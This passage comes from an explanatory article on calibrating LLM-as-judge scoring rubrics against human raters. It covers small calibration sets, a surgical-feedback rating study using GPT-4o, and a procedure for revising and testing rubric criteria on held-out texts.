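| 10 | 0.063 | 0.066 |
| 20 | 0.086 | 0.086 |
| 40 | 0.112 | 0.109 |
| 80 | 0.131 | 0.132 |
| 160 | 0.144 | 0.150 |

Small calibration sets did real harm. Within one criterion, a straight line with a positive slope keeps the answers in the same order, but one with a negative slope reverses them. If the true correlation is 0.14, a slope fitted to five answers will be negative about 40% of the time. With 160 answers, this happens about 4% of the time. (A positive slope can still change these results a little, because the calculation pools four criteria and each has its own correction.)

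The paper concludes that the gain required human-rated examples in the prompt and that rescaling could not replace them. The experiment supports this for correlation, but correlation doesn't measure severity, which the offsets in the essay audit did reduce. The experiment also doesn't show that the human ratings caused the gain. A prompt with the same examples but shuffled ratings would test that. If the correlation rose just as much, the gain would be due to the sample answers or the format.

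### Adding the judge's mistakes to the rubric

Researchers also have to decide which human-rated examples to show the judge. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* favored short answers as examples and covered a range of ratings. *A Multi-Instance LLM Framework for Rating the Quality of Surgical Feedback* (Kocielnik, Knudsen and colleagues, 2026) chose texts that the judge had apparently scored wrongly.

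GPT-4o, the judge, scored 4,210 remarks surgeons made to trainees during operations on six criteria, each from 1 to 5. Two raters with surgical knowledge first scored 30 of the remarks. If both independently gave the same score and GPT-4o gave a different one, the remark was added to the rubric as an example, with at most two new examples for each level the rubric described. Requiring both raters to agree filters out many rating errors. If each rater is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the other, both will be wrong about only 4% of the remarks.

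The finished clarity scale includes these examples: "You know what to do" scores 1, "Adjust it a bit" scores 3, and "Move the instrument to the left" scores 5. A definition that only asked for clear remarks would leave the judge to decide how vague "a bit" is.

The raters then scored 30 different remarks, which had played no part in the revision. The table shows weighted kappa on those.

| Criterion | Between the two raters | Between GPT-4o and the raters' average |
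|---|---|---|
| Encouragement | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Urgency | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Actionability | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Timeliness | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Clarity | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Reflection | 0.71 | 0.74 |

This test is more convincing than GUIDE's because it uses new texts, but it is small. The 95% interval for GPT-4o on clarity runs from 0.49 to 0.92. The researchers also selected the remarks to cover the whole scale, which tends to raise kappa, and the raters' average is easier to match than a single rater's scores. GPT-4o's higher figures on four criteria therefore don't show that it outperforms a person.

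The paper gives no kappas for the original rubric on the same 30 remarks, so it isn't clear how much the examples helped. Scoring those remarks again with the old prompt would show this without any new human ratings.

Examples probably can't fix the timeliness criterion, because it depends on whether a remark came immediately after the trainee's action, and the raters and GPT-4o had only the transcribed remark.

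A rubric revised around one judge's mistakes may also suit another judge less well. When Mistral Small 3.2 used the same rubric, its encouragement scores agreed with GPT-4o's at a kappa of only 0.25. Kocielnik and colleagues recommend rechecking the scores against human raters whenever the judge changes.

### A criterion before and after revision

In the invented example about the seasons, the rater gave the answer a 4 for coherence and the judge gave it a 3. Suppose the judge also scores coherence about a point too low on other answers with factual errors, but not on accurate ones. The old wording could be part of the cause, because a judge may count a false explanation as illogical.

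| Before | After |
|---|---|
| Coherence, 0 to 4: Is the answer clear and logical? | Coherence, 0 to 4: How easy is the answer to follow? Consider the wording, the order of ideas, repetition and whether any part contradicts another. Score factual errors under correctness, not here. Example: "The Earth's axis is tilted, so in summer your half of the planet is closer to the Sun" gets a 4. It is wrong but clear. |

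The new wording is closer to the definition HelpSteer2's raters used. BoRP's rewritten rubric for verbosity, by contrast, moved away from what the raters had scored. The revision may still fail, since Hu and colleagues found that telling models to consider only the stated criterion helped little. A simple procedure can check it:

1. **Rate.** At least two people score every text on each attribute, using the same definitions as the judge. Before anyone compares their scores with the judge's, set half of the texts aside.
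2. **Compare by attribute.** On the other half, calculate the average gap and the kappa or correlation for each attribute. If the gap is similar on all texts, an offset may be enough. Otherwise, read the texts where the raters agree with each other but not with the judge.
3. **Revise.** Look for a cause that several texts share, and change one criterion at a time. Add one or two of these texts as examples if the wording alone leaves room for doubt.
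4. **Test on unseen texts.** Score the reserved texts with the old and new prompts, and compare all the attributes, including those whose wording stayed the same.

Suppose 50 texts are reserved for testing, and on 15 of them only one of the two prompts matches the raters' coherence score. If the new prompt is right on 12 and the old one on 3, the improvement is probably real, because two equally good prompts would produce a split at least this uneven only about 4% of the time. A split of 9 to 6 would be weak evidence, since equally good prompts would produce one at least that uneven about 60% of the time. If the researcher then uses these 50 texts to revise the wording again, they become part of the calibration set, and the next version needs to be tested on new texts.
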